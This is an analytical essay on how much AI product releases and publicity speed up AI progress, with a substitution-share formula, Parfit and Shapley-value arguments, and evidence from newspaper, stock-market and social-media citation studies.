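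A commenter on Conjecture's essay gave a better test. Closing an overhang early is clearly harmless only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and doing it early has no further effects, such as people spending more money sooner because of an impressive demonstration or using the extra time with better models to find new ideas. ChatGPT fails this test if it drew in money early, which both Christiano and Habryka believed. Some of the lost time may still be recovered, but an attention effect by definition breaks the condition for recovering all of it.

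### When catching up is complete

In *Cruxes for overhang*, the research group AI Impacts described two simple models of what happens when a leading lab stops large training runs and later resumes them. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab catches up to where it would have been without the pause, so c is 1. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate and the lab stays behind by the full length of the pause, so c is 0. AI Impacts puts the true answer somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

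For a technique such as RLHF, c could be close to 1. Christiano thought the lack of a technique was particularly unlikely to slow progress for long, because researchers would quickly find one once it mattered, without having to build a factory first.

Hardware is different. The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that AI capabilities wouldn't quickly and fully catch up after a pause in large training runs, because they depend on hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. In the comments, one view was that a chip shortage made a sudden jump after a pause unlikely. A commenter replied with an example in which Nvidia releases three new generations of chips during a three-year pause. If each were four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would then buy 4³ = 64 times as much computing power.

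That example assumes that Nvidia would keep up its pace after its biggest customers stopped training larger models. Christiano told Patel that Nvidia probably couldn't keep making more GPUs during a pause, because it depends on demand. He thought a pause would pretty clearly do more harm than good if companies could go on making chips and building data centres.

This weakens the overhang argument when attention comes late. Without ChatGPT, many chip orders would also have come later, and manufacturers would have had less reason to expand. Fewer chips would then have been available for catching up when attention arrived. The same applies to power, since data centre demand has led to attempts to build and restart nuclear plants.

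Christiano's estimates support the same conclusion. Speeding up every input to AI by one day must bring powerful AI exactly one day closer, so c has to average zero across all inputs. He thought it was probably above zero for software and AI-specific investment but well below zero for the quantity and quality of computing hardware. If publicity brings in money for engineers who find the obvious improvements sooner, much of the gain may disappear later. But if it leads TSMC to build a factory sooner, the gain may be larger than it first appears. This is the best reply to the overhang argument, and it means the discount depends on what the money buys.

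Staff and data could also limit how quickly the counterfactual world catches up. Scientists take years to train, and a company can't collect conversations with users before it has a popular product.

In a comment on Conjecture's essay, Christiano thought it very plausible that making AI look better a year sooner would bring powerful AI forward by half a year. If ChatGPT brought the wakeup forward by 15 weeks, the same ratio would bring powerful AI forward by 7.5 weeks, which is close to the bottom of Habryka's range and well above Christiano's own one to four weeks. The comparison is loose because he was talking about AI in general, not a single product. But the effect can still be large after a discount of half.

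There is some historical evidence on sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found that something like a hardware overhang was uncommon in other technologies. The best example in the LessWrong discussion of it was land speed records, where the overhang was partial and didn't last. The US navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar, but the navies of the other great powers didn't. This is a reason to doubt that c is usually close to 1, though few of these technologies attracted money as quickly as AI did after ChatGPT.

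Recent forecasts for AI differ widely depending on the kind of delay. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in the AI Futures Project's model this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. That means a c of about 0.93 to 0.95. The company loses little time because other research continues during the six weeks.

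Amodei also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use each new frontier model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model.

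If ChatGPT only moved a few spending decisions forward, its effect is more like that of the six-week delay, and most of it may disappear. If it raised research budgets every year afterwards, its effect is more like that of the waiting period. Neither forecast is directly about publicity, and both come from one model of AI progress.

The time horizon also matters, because if catching up requires new chip factories, there may not be time to build them. When Christiano first spoke to Patel in 2023, he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040. By November 2026, in a second *Paul Christiano* interview (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. He also wanted AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they could keep their models and research secrets secure. Someone who expects powerful AI that soon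 should discount publicity much less. If a substitute event would come after 15 weeks, 29% of the original effect survives over a one-year horizon, compared with 6% over five years. Having less time to catch up would shrink the discount further.

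## The case for giving attention its own discount

Counting attention at full weight assumes that nothing else would have drawn it, and applying the idea's discount to it assumes that a later event would have drawn all of it. The truth could easily lie in between. If ChatGPT had never come out, GPT-4 might have brought in most of the same investors a few months later, while the rest put their money into something else. If attention is partly replaceable in this way, people should estimate its replaceability separately from the idea's.

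ChatGPT's launch shows why an idea's replaceability is a poor guide to the effect of publicity. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which it had also trained with RLHF, only a few days earlier. Because the technique was already in use before ChatGPT appeared, the formula for ideas would give ChatGPT's publicity an effect of zero, even though ChatGPT was the model people noticed.

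### A formula for attention

The substitution share, s, is the fraction of the original attention effect that a substitute event would have reproduced. The formula below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose the publicity around a release speeds up the whole field by a rate r, and the boost lasts until the horizon H. The actual world gains r × H. Without the release, nothing extra happens for W weeks. Then a substitute event brings a boost of s × r, which lasts for the remaining H − W weeks. The release is responsible for the difference:

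r × H − s × r × (H − W)

Dividing by r × H gives the share of the original estimate that survives:

1 − s × (1 − W/H)

The share is 1, or full weight, when s = 0, and falls to W/H, the same as for an idea, when s = 1. The formula can also be written as (1 − s) + s × W/H. The first term is attention that would never have come without the release, and the second is pull-forward, attention that would have come anyway W weeks later.

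In the running example, r is 2%, the horizon is 260 weeks and the wait is 26 weeks. Counting the attention effect at full weight gives 5.2 weeks of acceleration, and applying the idea's discount gives 0.52. If s = 0.8, the share kept is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, so the release speeds up AI by about 1.5 weeks. The fifth of the attention that had no substitute accounts for 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04 of those weeks, and the four fifths that would have come later anyway account for 0.42. Assuming a perfect substitute can therefore miss most of the effect, even when the substitute is good.

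The same s can describe uncertainty. An 80% chance of a perfect substitute after 26 weeks, with a 20% chance of none before the horizon, also gives 1.5 weeks.

When the substitute event also happened in the actual world, only the extra attention it would have attracted without the original event counts as substitution. GPT-4, for example, did come out, and it attracted attention on top of ChatGPT's. To take invented figures, suppose ChatGPT sped up progress by 2%, GPT-4 then added another 0.5%, and GPT-4 alone would have added 2.1%. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have made up only 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6 of ChatGPT's 2 points, so s is 0.8 rather than 1.

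Substitution may also come in stages. If one event after 26 weeks would have reproduced half of the boost, and another after 104 weeks would have raised that to 90%, the counterfactual world gains 0.02 × (0.5 × 78 + 0.9 × 156) = 3.6 weeks, which reduces the credit for the release from 5.2 weeks to 1.6. Counting only the first event would have reduced it to 2.9 weeks.

### Boosts that fade

A lot of publicity fades before the horizon. If the 2% boost lasts only eight weeks, the actual world gains 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 weeks, or about a day. If a substitute comes along after 26 weeks and produces a boost 80% as large, also for eight weeks, the counterfactual world gains 0.128 weeks. The release's net effect is therefore 0.032 weeks, or about five hours.

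The share kept is now 1 − s, which does not depend on W. The result at the horizon is the same whether the substitute comes after 10 weeks or 200, as long as its eight weeks are over by then.

Publishing an idea early gives a head start that lasts even after a rival would have found it. A short burst of attention happens only once, whether the paper causes it now or a rival causes it later. If the later burst would be just as big, the world without the paper catches up completely, so attention can deserve a larger discount than an idea.

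| Substitution share | Lasting boost: share kept | Lasting boost: acceleration | Eight-week boost: share kept | Eight-week boost: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.2 weeks | 100% | 27 hours |
| 0.5 | 55% | 2.9 weeks | 50% | 13 hours |
| 0.8 | 28% | 1.5 weeks | 20% | 5 hours |
| 1 | 10% | 0.52 weeks | 0% | None |

Both cases come from one more general formula. If each boost lasts D weeks, the share kept is

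1 − s × min(D, H − W) / min(D, H)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. The horizon decides which case applies. With H = 260, W = 26 and s = 0.8, a boost that lasts three years counts as fading, because the substitute's three years would also end in time, and the release keeps 20%. With a two-year horizon the same boost counts as lasting, and the release keeps 1 − 0.8 × 78/104 = 40%. People who expect very powerful AI soon should worry more about attention of this kind arriving early.

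Attention to news fits the fading case. Axios' *What captured America's attention in 2018* (2019) reports that Google searches for some of the year's biggest news stories stayed above normal for a median of seven days. Ordinary search surges are much shorter. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) covers 7.6 million surges that Google flagged in 125 countries between November 2024 and January 2026. The median surge lasted 3.3 hours and the longest 47.8 hours. About 15% had no recorded end, so the researchers assumed the latest plausible time. The true durations are therefore shorter, if anything.

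These figures measure how long people keep searching for something, not how long they act on it. An investor may read about a new chatbot for ten minutes and then sign a contract that runs for years.

Money spent on data centres fits the lasting case better, because a data centre keeps supplying computing power long after the headlines that helped to justify it. But its chips become outdated as better ones come out. A company might also build early and then spend less the following year, in which case the publicity changed little besides the date of the spending.

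Most big releases probably do some of both, and the two effects can be calculated separately and added. Suppose a release leads engineers everywhere to try new things, which speeds up progress by 5% for eight weeks, and also brings in money that speeds it up by 0.5% until the horizon. Before any discount, the burst is worth 0.4 weeks and the money 1.3 weeks. If s is 0.8 for both, they are worth 0.08 and 0.36 weeks after the discount. The lasting boost is a tenth of the size but is worth more than four times as much, so the attention a release gets at the time is a poor guide to its total effect.

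### When several events were ready to do it

An effect is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it. In the standard example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made any difference, given what the other did, but together they killed him.

In another of Parfit's cases, one person tricks the victim into drinking a poison that kills within minutes, and a second person kills him before it takes effect. The second killer shortens his life by only those few minutes. AI releases come one after another, so they are closer to this case, with W corresponding to the few minutes.

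If ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a rival's chatbot would each have been enough to get investors interested in AI, a company can truthfully say that its own launch hardly mattered, even though the launches together caused the boom.

Parfit thought at the time that in such cases we should judge sets of acts. Each gunman acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together does harm. The group has to be the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire, Parfit's example. On that test, a company with nothing close to release would bear no responsibility for the boom.

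A few years later, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit wrote that the mistake had been his, and that the expected effects of single acts are enough. If a person loses nothing by holding back, they should do so whenever there is the slightest chance that enough others will too, because it can't make things worse and may make them better. If they would lose something, they have to estimate how likely the others are to hold back.

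An AI company does lose something by delaying a launch, so it needs that estimate. In the running example, if the company is certain that a rival would follow with an equally striking launch after 26 weeks, cancelling its own launch gains the world 0.52 weeks. If there is a 20% chance that the rival would cancel too, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 5.2, or about 1.5 weeks. This matches the earlier figure because a 20% chance of no substitute is one way for s to be 0.8.

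Uncertainty about the other events matters just as much when nobody is holding back. The forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* gives the example of the vaccines that regulators in Britain, Sweden, Germany and the United States approved in December 2020. In hindsight, each of the three western vaccines seems to have had a tiny counterfactual effect, because the other two existed. But nobody knew beforehand which would work. If each team had an independent 50% chance, each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5%, while the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5%. The post concludes that adding up each team's counterfactual effect undervalues the whole effort.

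One commenter answered that 12.5% was still the right figure for a team that knew the other two would try. This seems correct, and publicity works similarly. If a release has already caught on, and two later ones would each have had an independent 50% chance of doing the same, the chance that at least one would have is 75%, so s is 0.75, ignoring any difference in size.

Independence is doubtful here, though. If people had underrated language models, as Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, ChatGPT's success is evidence that the next good release would also have succeeded, and s should be higher than 0.75. If ChatGPT caught on because of a lucky choice of interface, its success is much weaker evidence about other releases.

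### Shapley values

Some people respond to overdetermination by changing how they share out credit. The usual tool is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained it by imagining that the participants arrive in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each participant's value is the average of what they add when they arrive. In symbols, as Weisstein, in *Shapley Value*, writes it for the online encyclopedia MathWorld, participant i among n gets

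φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group that leaves out i, |S| is the number of members in the group, and v is what a group produces by itself. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. (This S is a group of participants and has nothing to do with the substitution share.)

Suppose release A alone would draw $10 billion into AI, release B alone would draw $8 billion, and the two together draw $12 billion.

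| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| B, then A | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| Average (Shapley value) | $7 billion | $5 billion |

Shapley values always add up to the total, which here is $12 billion. The counterfactual effects are 12 − 8 = $4 billion for A and 12 − 10 = $2 billion for B, so half of the total is not attributed to either release alone. Without A, B would have drawn $8 billion instead of $2 billion, so it would have replaced $6 billion of A's $10 billion, and the substitution share s is 0.6. A is credited with 1 − s, or 40%, of its $10 billion, which equals its counterfactual effect of $4 billion. This calculation leaves out timing, since A also brought the other $6 billion forward.

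Shapley values also deal with the opposite problem, in which credits add up to more than the total because several causes were all necessary. In one of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If two people each have a right glove and a third has a left glove, losing one right glove changes nothing, while losing the left glove costs the whole dollar. The Shapley values are about 17 cents for each right glove and 67 cents for the left one. Transformers are like the left glove, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 are like the two right ones.

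Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued for using Shapley values instead of counterfactuals. He pointed out that Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual effect of zero on the invention of calculus, since the other would have invented it anyway, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. In his AI example, ten people each copy and release GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had at first declined to publish in full, and the damage is done as soon as the first copy is out. No one person's release makes a difference, but the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage.

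Sempere thought people should use Shapley values to make decisions too. In his example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. One project needs both of their contributions and produces 15 units of good, while two smaller projects need one contribution each and produce 10 units apiece. If both fund the joint project, each can claim credit for all 15 units, since the project would fail without them, and 15 is more than the 10 they would get from acting alone. So they fund it and produce 15 units instead of the 20 they could have produced separately. Each contribution to the joint project has a Shapley value of only 7.5, so using Shapley values would have led them to fund the smaller projects.

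Using Shapley values works only while both Alice and Bob are still deciding. If Bob has already paid into the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere. If she compared her Shapley value of 7.5 with the 10, she would wrongly go elsewhere.

Parfit described a similar case. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform are enough to raise the lift that saves them. Four people are already willing to go. A fifth could join them or save ten people somewhere else. Dividing the hundred lives equally credits each of the five rescuers with 20, which is more than ten, so the fifth person joins and the ten people die, even though the other four could have saved the miners without help. Parfit used the case to object to dividing the total equally, but the objection also applies to the Shapley value, which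 gives each of five interchangeable rescuers the same 20 lives.

A lab deciding whether to publish when its rivals will go ahead regardless is in the position of the fifth rescuer. It needs to know what its own choice would change, which it can work out from s, W and the size of the boost. Using a Shapley value could lead it to give up the benefits of publishing to avoid a harm that would happen anyway.

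Several commenters on the vaccine post accepted that the Shapley value is useful mainly when other people's decisions are still open and might respond to one's own. When only one decision is open, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual effect. One commenter added that people who share a goal can often do better by agreeing who does what than by following either rule.

Assigning responsibility after the fact is a different question from deciding what to do. If a government wanted several AI companies to share the cost of a race that their launches had started together, charging each for its counterfactual effect might leave them all owing nothing, while Shapley values would divide the whole cost among them. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, treats Parfit's argument as settling the matter in favour of counterfactuals. A reader replied that the critics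 it attacks were discussing how to share credit, whereas Parfit was discussing how to decide. That reader seems right, and much of the argument over whether OpenAI "caused" the AI boom confuses the same two questions.

### What has to be estimated

The middle view needs four estimates besides the horizon: the size of the boost, the substitution share, the waiting time for a substitute event, and how long the boost lasts. The table starts from the running example and changes one estimate at a time.

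| Change to the example | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| None (2% boost, s = 0.8, W = 26 weeks, lasts to the horizon) | 1.5 weeks |
| Boost of 4% | 2.9 weeks |
| s = 0.6 | 2.4 weeks |
| W = 52 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| Boost lasts only one year | 0.2 weeks |

Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.6 has more effect than doubling the wait, although debates about replaceability mostly concern how far behind the rivals were. How long the boost lasts matters most in this example, but the Habryka–Christiano exchange barely discussed it, apart from Christiano's remark that a single year of extra investment would count for less.

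Their totals allow a rough guess at s. Suppose Habryka's 8–16 weeks is the effect of ChatGPT before any discount, and Christiano's 1–4 weeks is what remains after it. The share kept is then between 1/16 and 4/8. With GPT-4 as the substitute, arriving 15 weeks later, and a lasting boost measured over five years, s is between 0.53 and 0.99. This range is probably too high, because the calculation attributes their whole disagreement to substitution, when some of it came from Habryka's belief that the ChatGPT money was aimed more directly at AGI.

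## Whether publicity matters apart from content, and whether the source matters

All of these calculations multiply the size of the boost from publicity, so if publicity adds nothing to the influence the content would have had anyway, the attention effect is zero whatever the discount. It is hard to check whether publicity adds anything, because journalists and investors tend to pick out good work, which would have had some influence without them. A convincing study needs cases where work got or missed publicity for reasons unrelated to its content.

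### A strike and a mailing list

From August to November 1978, a strike stopped the New York Times from selling copies, though it still printed a reduced edition for the record. Its journalists still chose medical papers to write about, but the public never saw the articles. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, used the strike to separate the effect of the newspaper's judgement from the effect of its publicity, in a study that UCSD (1991) described in a press release.

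Phillips and his colleagues compared 1979 New England Journal of Medicine articles that the Times had covered with articles it had ignored from the same category of the same issue. The covered articles got 73% more citations in their first year and stayed ahead in each of the ten years after publication. The publicity itself seems to have mattered, not just the journalists' skill at recognising important papers, because articles they picked during the strike, when the Times distributed no copies, gained no such advantage.

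The weak point is the strike sample, which covers about a dozen weekly issues, so a few heavily cited papers in the comparison group could hide a real advantage. The journalists may also have chosen papers less carefully when they knew nobody would buy the newspaper.

The National Bureau of Economic Research sends out a weekly email listing new economics working papers. The order was effectively random, so a paper's position didn't depend on its content. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) found in *It's Good to Be First* that papers at the top of the list were about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited. They suggested that busy readers skim the first few titles and stop.

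So publicity changes what specialists read, even when they could make a better-informed choice by reading a few more lines. But a reader who opens the top paper might have opened another if the order had been different. Some of the 30% probably came from papers lower on the list, and economics as a whole may not have moved any faster. The same applies when an engineer has an afternoon to spend on one of two machine learning papers. Publicity speeds up the field if the method it promotes is better than the one the engineer would otherwise have tried, or if it brings in people and money from outside.

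### EntreMed

The best-known case of publicity bringing in outside money is EntreMed, a small Maryland biotechnology company with the rights to two proteins that cut off a tumour's blood supply. In November 1997, the Harvard scientist Judah Folkman reported in *Nature* that one of them, endostatin, had nearly eliminated several kinds of tumour in mice. EntreMed's share price rose from around $10 to more than $15, and then interest faded.

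Five months later, on Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times put the research on its front page. The shares had closed at $12.06 on Friday. On Monday they reached $85 and closed at $51.81, more than four times Friday's price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity*. They stayed above $30 for three weeks. After that, the price moved sharply whenever there was news.

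| Date | Share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 1998 | $12.06 | None |
| 4 May 1998 | $51.81 | Front-page story the day before |
| 8 May 1998 | $33.25 | Other newspapers cast doubt on the story |
| 12 November 1998 | $24.88 | Government researchers couldn't reproduce the results |
| 10 February 1999 | $12.88 | A drug company dropped the other protein, angiostatin |
| 11 February 1999 | $25.69 | Government researchers reproduced the results after all |
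| March 1999 | $21.63 | A study suggested that other drugs might work better |

The shares fell 24% in one day on the November news, from about $33. That was close to their price at the end of the first week of May and almost three times their price before the story. The gain therefore seems to have lasted about half a year, until investors learned something new about the drugs. Ten months after the story, the price was still 79% higher than before it, though by then the good and bad results had also affected it.

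The front-page story contained some new information. In it, the head of the National Cancer Institute said that testing the drugs on patients was as high a priority as any he had. It also quoted James Watson, who shared the Nobel prize for the structure of DNA, as predicting that Folkman would cure cancer within two years, though Watson denied saying this. Investors could have learned something from both quotations, but some were also betting on the publicity itself. Over the weekend, people on internet message boards correctly predicted that a front-page story would send the price up.

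Other companies' shares rose too. Sugen, which had been quietly testing similar drugs on a small number of patients, rose 20% in a day. Techniclone's share price tripled after it put out a press release about an antibody that nobody had tried on patients. Publicity for one company drew money to its competitors, which resembles what Habryka feared ChatGPT had done.

A high share price doesn't fund research by itself, though, because the company receives nothing when one investor buys EntreMed shares from another. It gains only if it sells new shares or uses the higher price to raise money or recruit staff in some other way. The episode shows that attention can move a lot of money quickly, but not that cancer research went any faster.

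### Promoting papers at random

Most papers get a few posts on social media, and hardly any make the front page of a newspaper. Researchers can test the effect of social media posts by choosing at random which papers to promote.

In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch, Côté and colleagues tested the effect of tweeting papers from their own accounts. The 11 life scientists had about 15,000 followers each on average. Each chose a journal, and every month a coordinator picked five new articles from it at random, one to tweet and four as controls. This gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

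A tweet led to about 18 clicks on the link to the paper. In the five journals with download figures, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after, but the difference soon shrank. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations than the controls in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

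This doesn't show that the effect was zero. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a true gain of 12%, and at least 770 to detect one of 7%. Their data are compatible with a gain of either size, but hard to reconcile with a gain of 73%.

Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, found no gain either, but their trial is a weaker test. They randomised 177 papers in a neurosurgery journal, and the journal's account posted once about each of the 89 in the promoted group. After two years, the promoted papers averaged 5.35 citations and the others 7.09, a difference that could easily be chance. Website visits and downloads were also almost identical in the two groups, so the posts attracted too little attention for the trial to show how attention affects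 citations.

An earlier trial in heart surgery found a large effect. Its researchers picked four articles a day at random, and about a dozen accounts with a combined 52,983 followers tweeted and retweeted them. A year later, promoted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for controls. The table compares this trial with others, including three that Branch and colleagues also reviewed and a trial on heart papers, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* (Betz, Giordano and colleagues, 2023).

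| Papers | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 550 in life sciences | One tweet by a scientist with about 15,000 followers | 7–12% more after three years, not significant |
| 177 in neurosurgery | One post by a journal with under 3,500 followers | 25% fewer after two years, not significant |
| 162 on the heart | Four posts by a journal with about 400 followers | 26% fewer after about a year, not significant |
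| 130 in public health | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 13% more after two years, not significant |
| 694 on the heart, in European journals | Tweets from an account with a large following, plus free access | 12% more, significance disputed |
| 48 on headache | Press releases, custom graphics, social media, news outlets and Wikipedia | 11–19% more after two years, significant in two of three databases |
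| Heart surgery | Coordinated tweets from about a dozen accounts | 3.1 against 0.7 after one year, disputed |

Reach explains part of the heart-surgery result, but it can hardly explain all of it, because a full publicity campaign for the headache papers raised citations by less than a fifth. Several well-known surgeons tweeting the same article on the same day might also look like an endorsement, and Branch and colleagues suggested that heavy promotion may itself signal that a paper is worth citing. An outside reanalysis of the heart-surgery data found no citation benefit, while the original researchers stood by their result. Citation counts are very uneven, so a few popular papers can change the average of a small group. The effect seems most likely to be real but much smaller than reported.

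The promoted articles in the European trial came with a day of free access, which may have increased citations no matter who tweeted them. Editors had also chosen the articles beforehand for their likely interest to readers, as Betz and colleagues pointed out, and the journals' account has more than 90,000 followers. If promotion works mainly for papers that people would find interesting, a trial on randomly chosen papers will miss most of its effect. Vieli and colleagues had some evidence for this from an earlier campaign at their own journal, in which the editors promoted the articles they found most interesting. Readers viewed and downloaded those articles more often than the rest, but that could also be because the editors picked articles that would have been popular without promotion.

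### Machine learning's influencers

The study closest to AI covers two people who post about new machine learning papers to very large audiences on Twitter, now X. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, collected more than 8,000 papers that Aran Komatsuzaki and an account called AK shared between December 2018 and October 2023. The two shared half of the papers within a day of their first appearing online, before anybody could have cited them much.

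Weissburg and colleagues paired each shared paper with one that neither had shared. Both papers had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, and have a similar number of authors with similar citation records. Among papers that met those conditions, a computer matched pairs by the topic of their titles and abstracts. The matching used nine characteristics in total.

The papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. To check whether the shared papers were better, Weissburg and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for 939 pairs and found no significant difference.

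They also tried to estimate how much of the citation gap the sharing had caused. Reviewers' scores should depend on a paper's quality and not on whether someone tweeted it, so any gap in scores between shared and unshared papers should come from quality. They subtracted the score gap from the citation gap, and the estimate got smaller but stayed clearly above zero.

This works only if whatever makes a paper attractive to an influencer raises reviewers' scores as much as it raises citations. Hype probably doesn't, and Weissburg and colleagues list it among the things they couldn't measure. A striking demonstration or useful free software could attract both an influencer and thousands of citations without impressing reviewers. The scores were also available for only 13% of pairs. And the matching didn't include the authors' employer, so if influencers favour papers from famous labs, some of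 the effect of the lab's name will look like an effect of the tweet.

The contrast with the random trials has two possible explanations. Weissburg and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers rely on X more than people in other fields, which is plausible because the main conferences publish thousands of papers each year. But the two influencers chose which papers to share, so they may have picked ones that would have done well anyway, whereas Branch and colleagues shared papers at random. Both explanations are probably partly right, which would put the true effect of a share between the 7–12% found in the random experiment and the 70% or more implied by the medians.

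### Whose name is on the work

Premise 2 of the case for full weight is that the publicity came from this source, at this moment and in this form. If the source matters, the same idea from someone else would have drawn a different amount of attention.

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, tested whether the source matters by studying proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF announced each new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, its office staff often replaced some of the authors' names in these emails with "et al." when they were busy, especially just before meetings. Readers could still find every name on the proposal's first page. Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had chaired an IETF working group, a job rather like editing a journal.

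About 5.5% of proposals with no chair as an author reached publication. A chair's visible name raised that rate by about 10 percentage points. Hiding the name behind "et al." removed 6.6 of those points, after adjusting for the drop that occurred when an ordinary name was hidden. On these figures, two-thirds of a prominent author's advantage came from readers seeing the name in an email. The estimate relies on only 127 proposals with a hidden chair, and it can't separate a chair's prestige from a good publication record, because the two usually go together.

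The names helped proposals by attracting attention. Participants discussed a proposal on more mailing lists when they could see that a chair had written it, and Simcoe and Waguespack think that early comments helped the authors improve it. Hiding a name made no difference to proposals that the working groups had commissioned, because people were going to read those anyway. Almost half of those proposals were published.

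Merton called this tendency to give more credit to people who are already famous the Matthew effect. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) measured it using a prestigious award from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives biomedical scientists large research budgets. Since the money might improve a winner's later work, they looked only at papers that winners had published before the award. They matched each one with a paper from the same journal and year that had almost the same number of citations before the award, by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this one.

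The award had a small, short-lived effect on citations. Papers published three or more years earlier gained nothing. Papers from the year before the award got about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while a typical control paper got 68 in total. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and larger for papers on new topics, where readers had less information for judging quality. Without matching individual papers to controls, the estimated effect would have been much larger.

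Both studies suggest that a famous name matters most when readers have little time and can't easily judge the work. This fits a new preprint better than a product. Anyone could try ChatGPT for themselves, and the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled stock markets in January 2025 even though few Western investors had heard of it.

The fame of the source also affects the substitution share, s, even when the idea's waiting time is the same. If a small safety group publishes a method that Google would have published six months later, Google's version would probably have drawn at least as many readers, so s is close to 1 and most of the small group's attention effect is pull-forward. If Google publishes first and the small group would have followed six months later, s could be much lower.

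### Do AI companies' names matter?

Papers from AI companies get more citations. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted citations to work on generative AI. Anthropic averaged 131 per paper and Google DeepMind 72, and the companies' averages were far higher than those of leading American universities.

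Neither comparison separates the effect of a company's name from the effect of what its papers contain. Companies have more computing power and data than universities, and everybody else often has to use and cite their models. Anthropic's average also comes from only 62 papers, and a company that publishes so little may release only its strongest work. Nobody has hidden the names of AI labs from readers, as the IETF's office staff accidentally hid the names of its authors.

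*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two papers will collect more citations. Given a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and a less prominent paper that had appeared three days earlier, the model picked the Gemini report. Its written reasoning mentioned the Gemini brand and the media attention that Google's reports receive. The prediction would be right whether people cite such reports because of the name or because they use the models, so this example doesn't show which is the cause.

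### Ordinary papers and rare hits

For an ordinary paper, the attention effect is probably close to zero. The method in the running example makes the whole field 2% faster, which brings AI progress forward by 3.6 days after the discount for ideas. If a tweet got 12% more people to use the method, that would add about ten hours. Very few papers contain a method that speeds up the field by 2%, and most clicks from a tweet don't lead to anyone using the method. A researcher who worries about speeding up AI should think much harder about what an ordinary paper contains than about whether to post a link to it.

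The averages from the random trials tell us little about rare hits. Weissburg and colleagues concluded that sharing had a smaller effect on papers with very high citation counts. Before their correction for quality, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely than its match to be in the top half by citations, but only 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. Because far fewer papers make the top tenth, the smaller gap can still be a larger relative advantage. If the percentiles cover shared and unshared papers together, in equal numbers, 59.5% of shared papers and 40.5% of the others reached the top half, a ratio of about 1.5. For the top tenth, the shares were 14.5% and 5.5%, a ratio of more than 2.5. Sharing is associated with a larger relative advantage among the hits, although an influencer's good judgement would also show most there.

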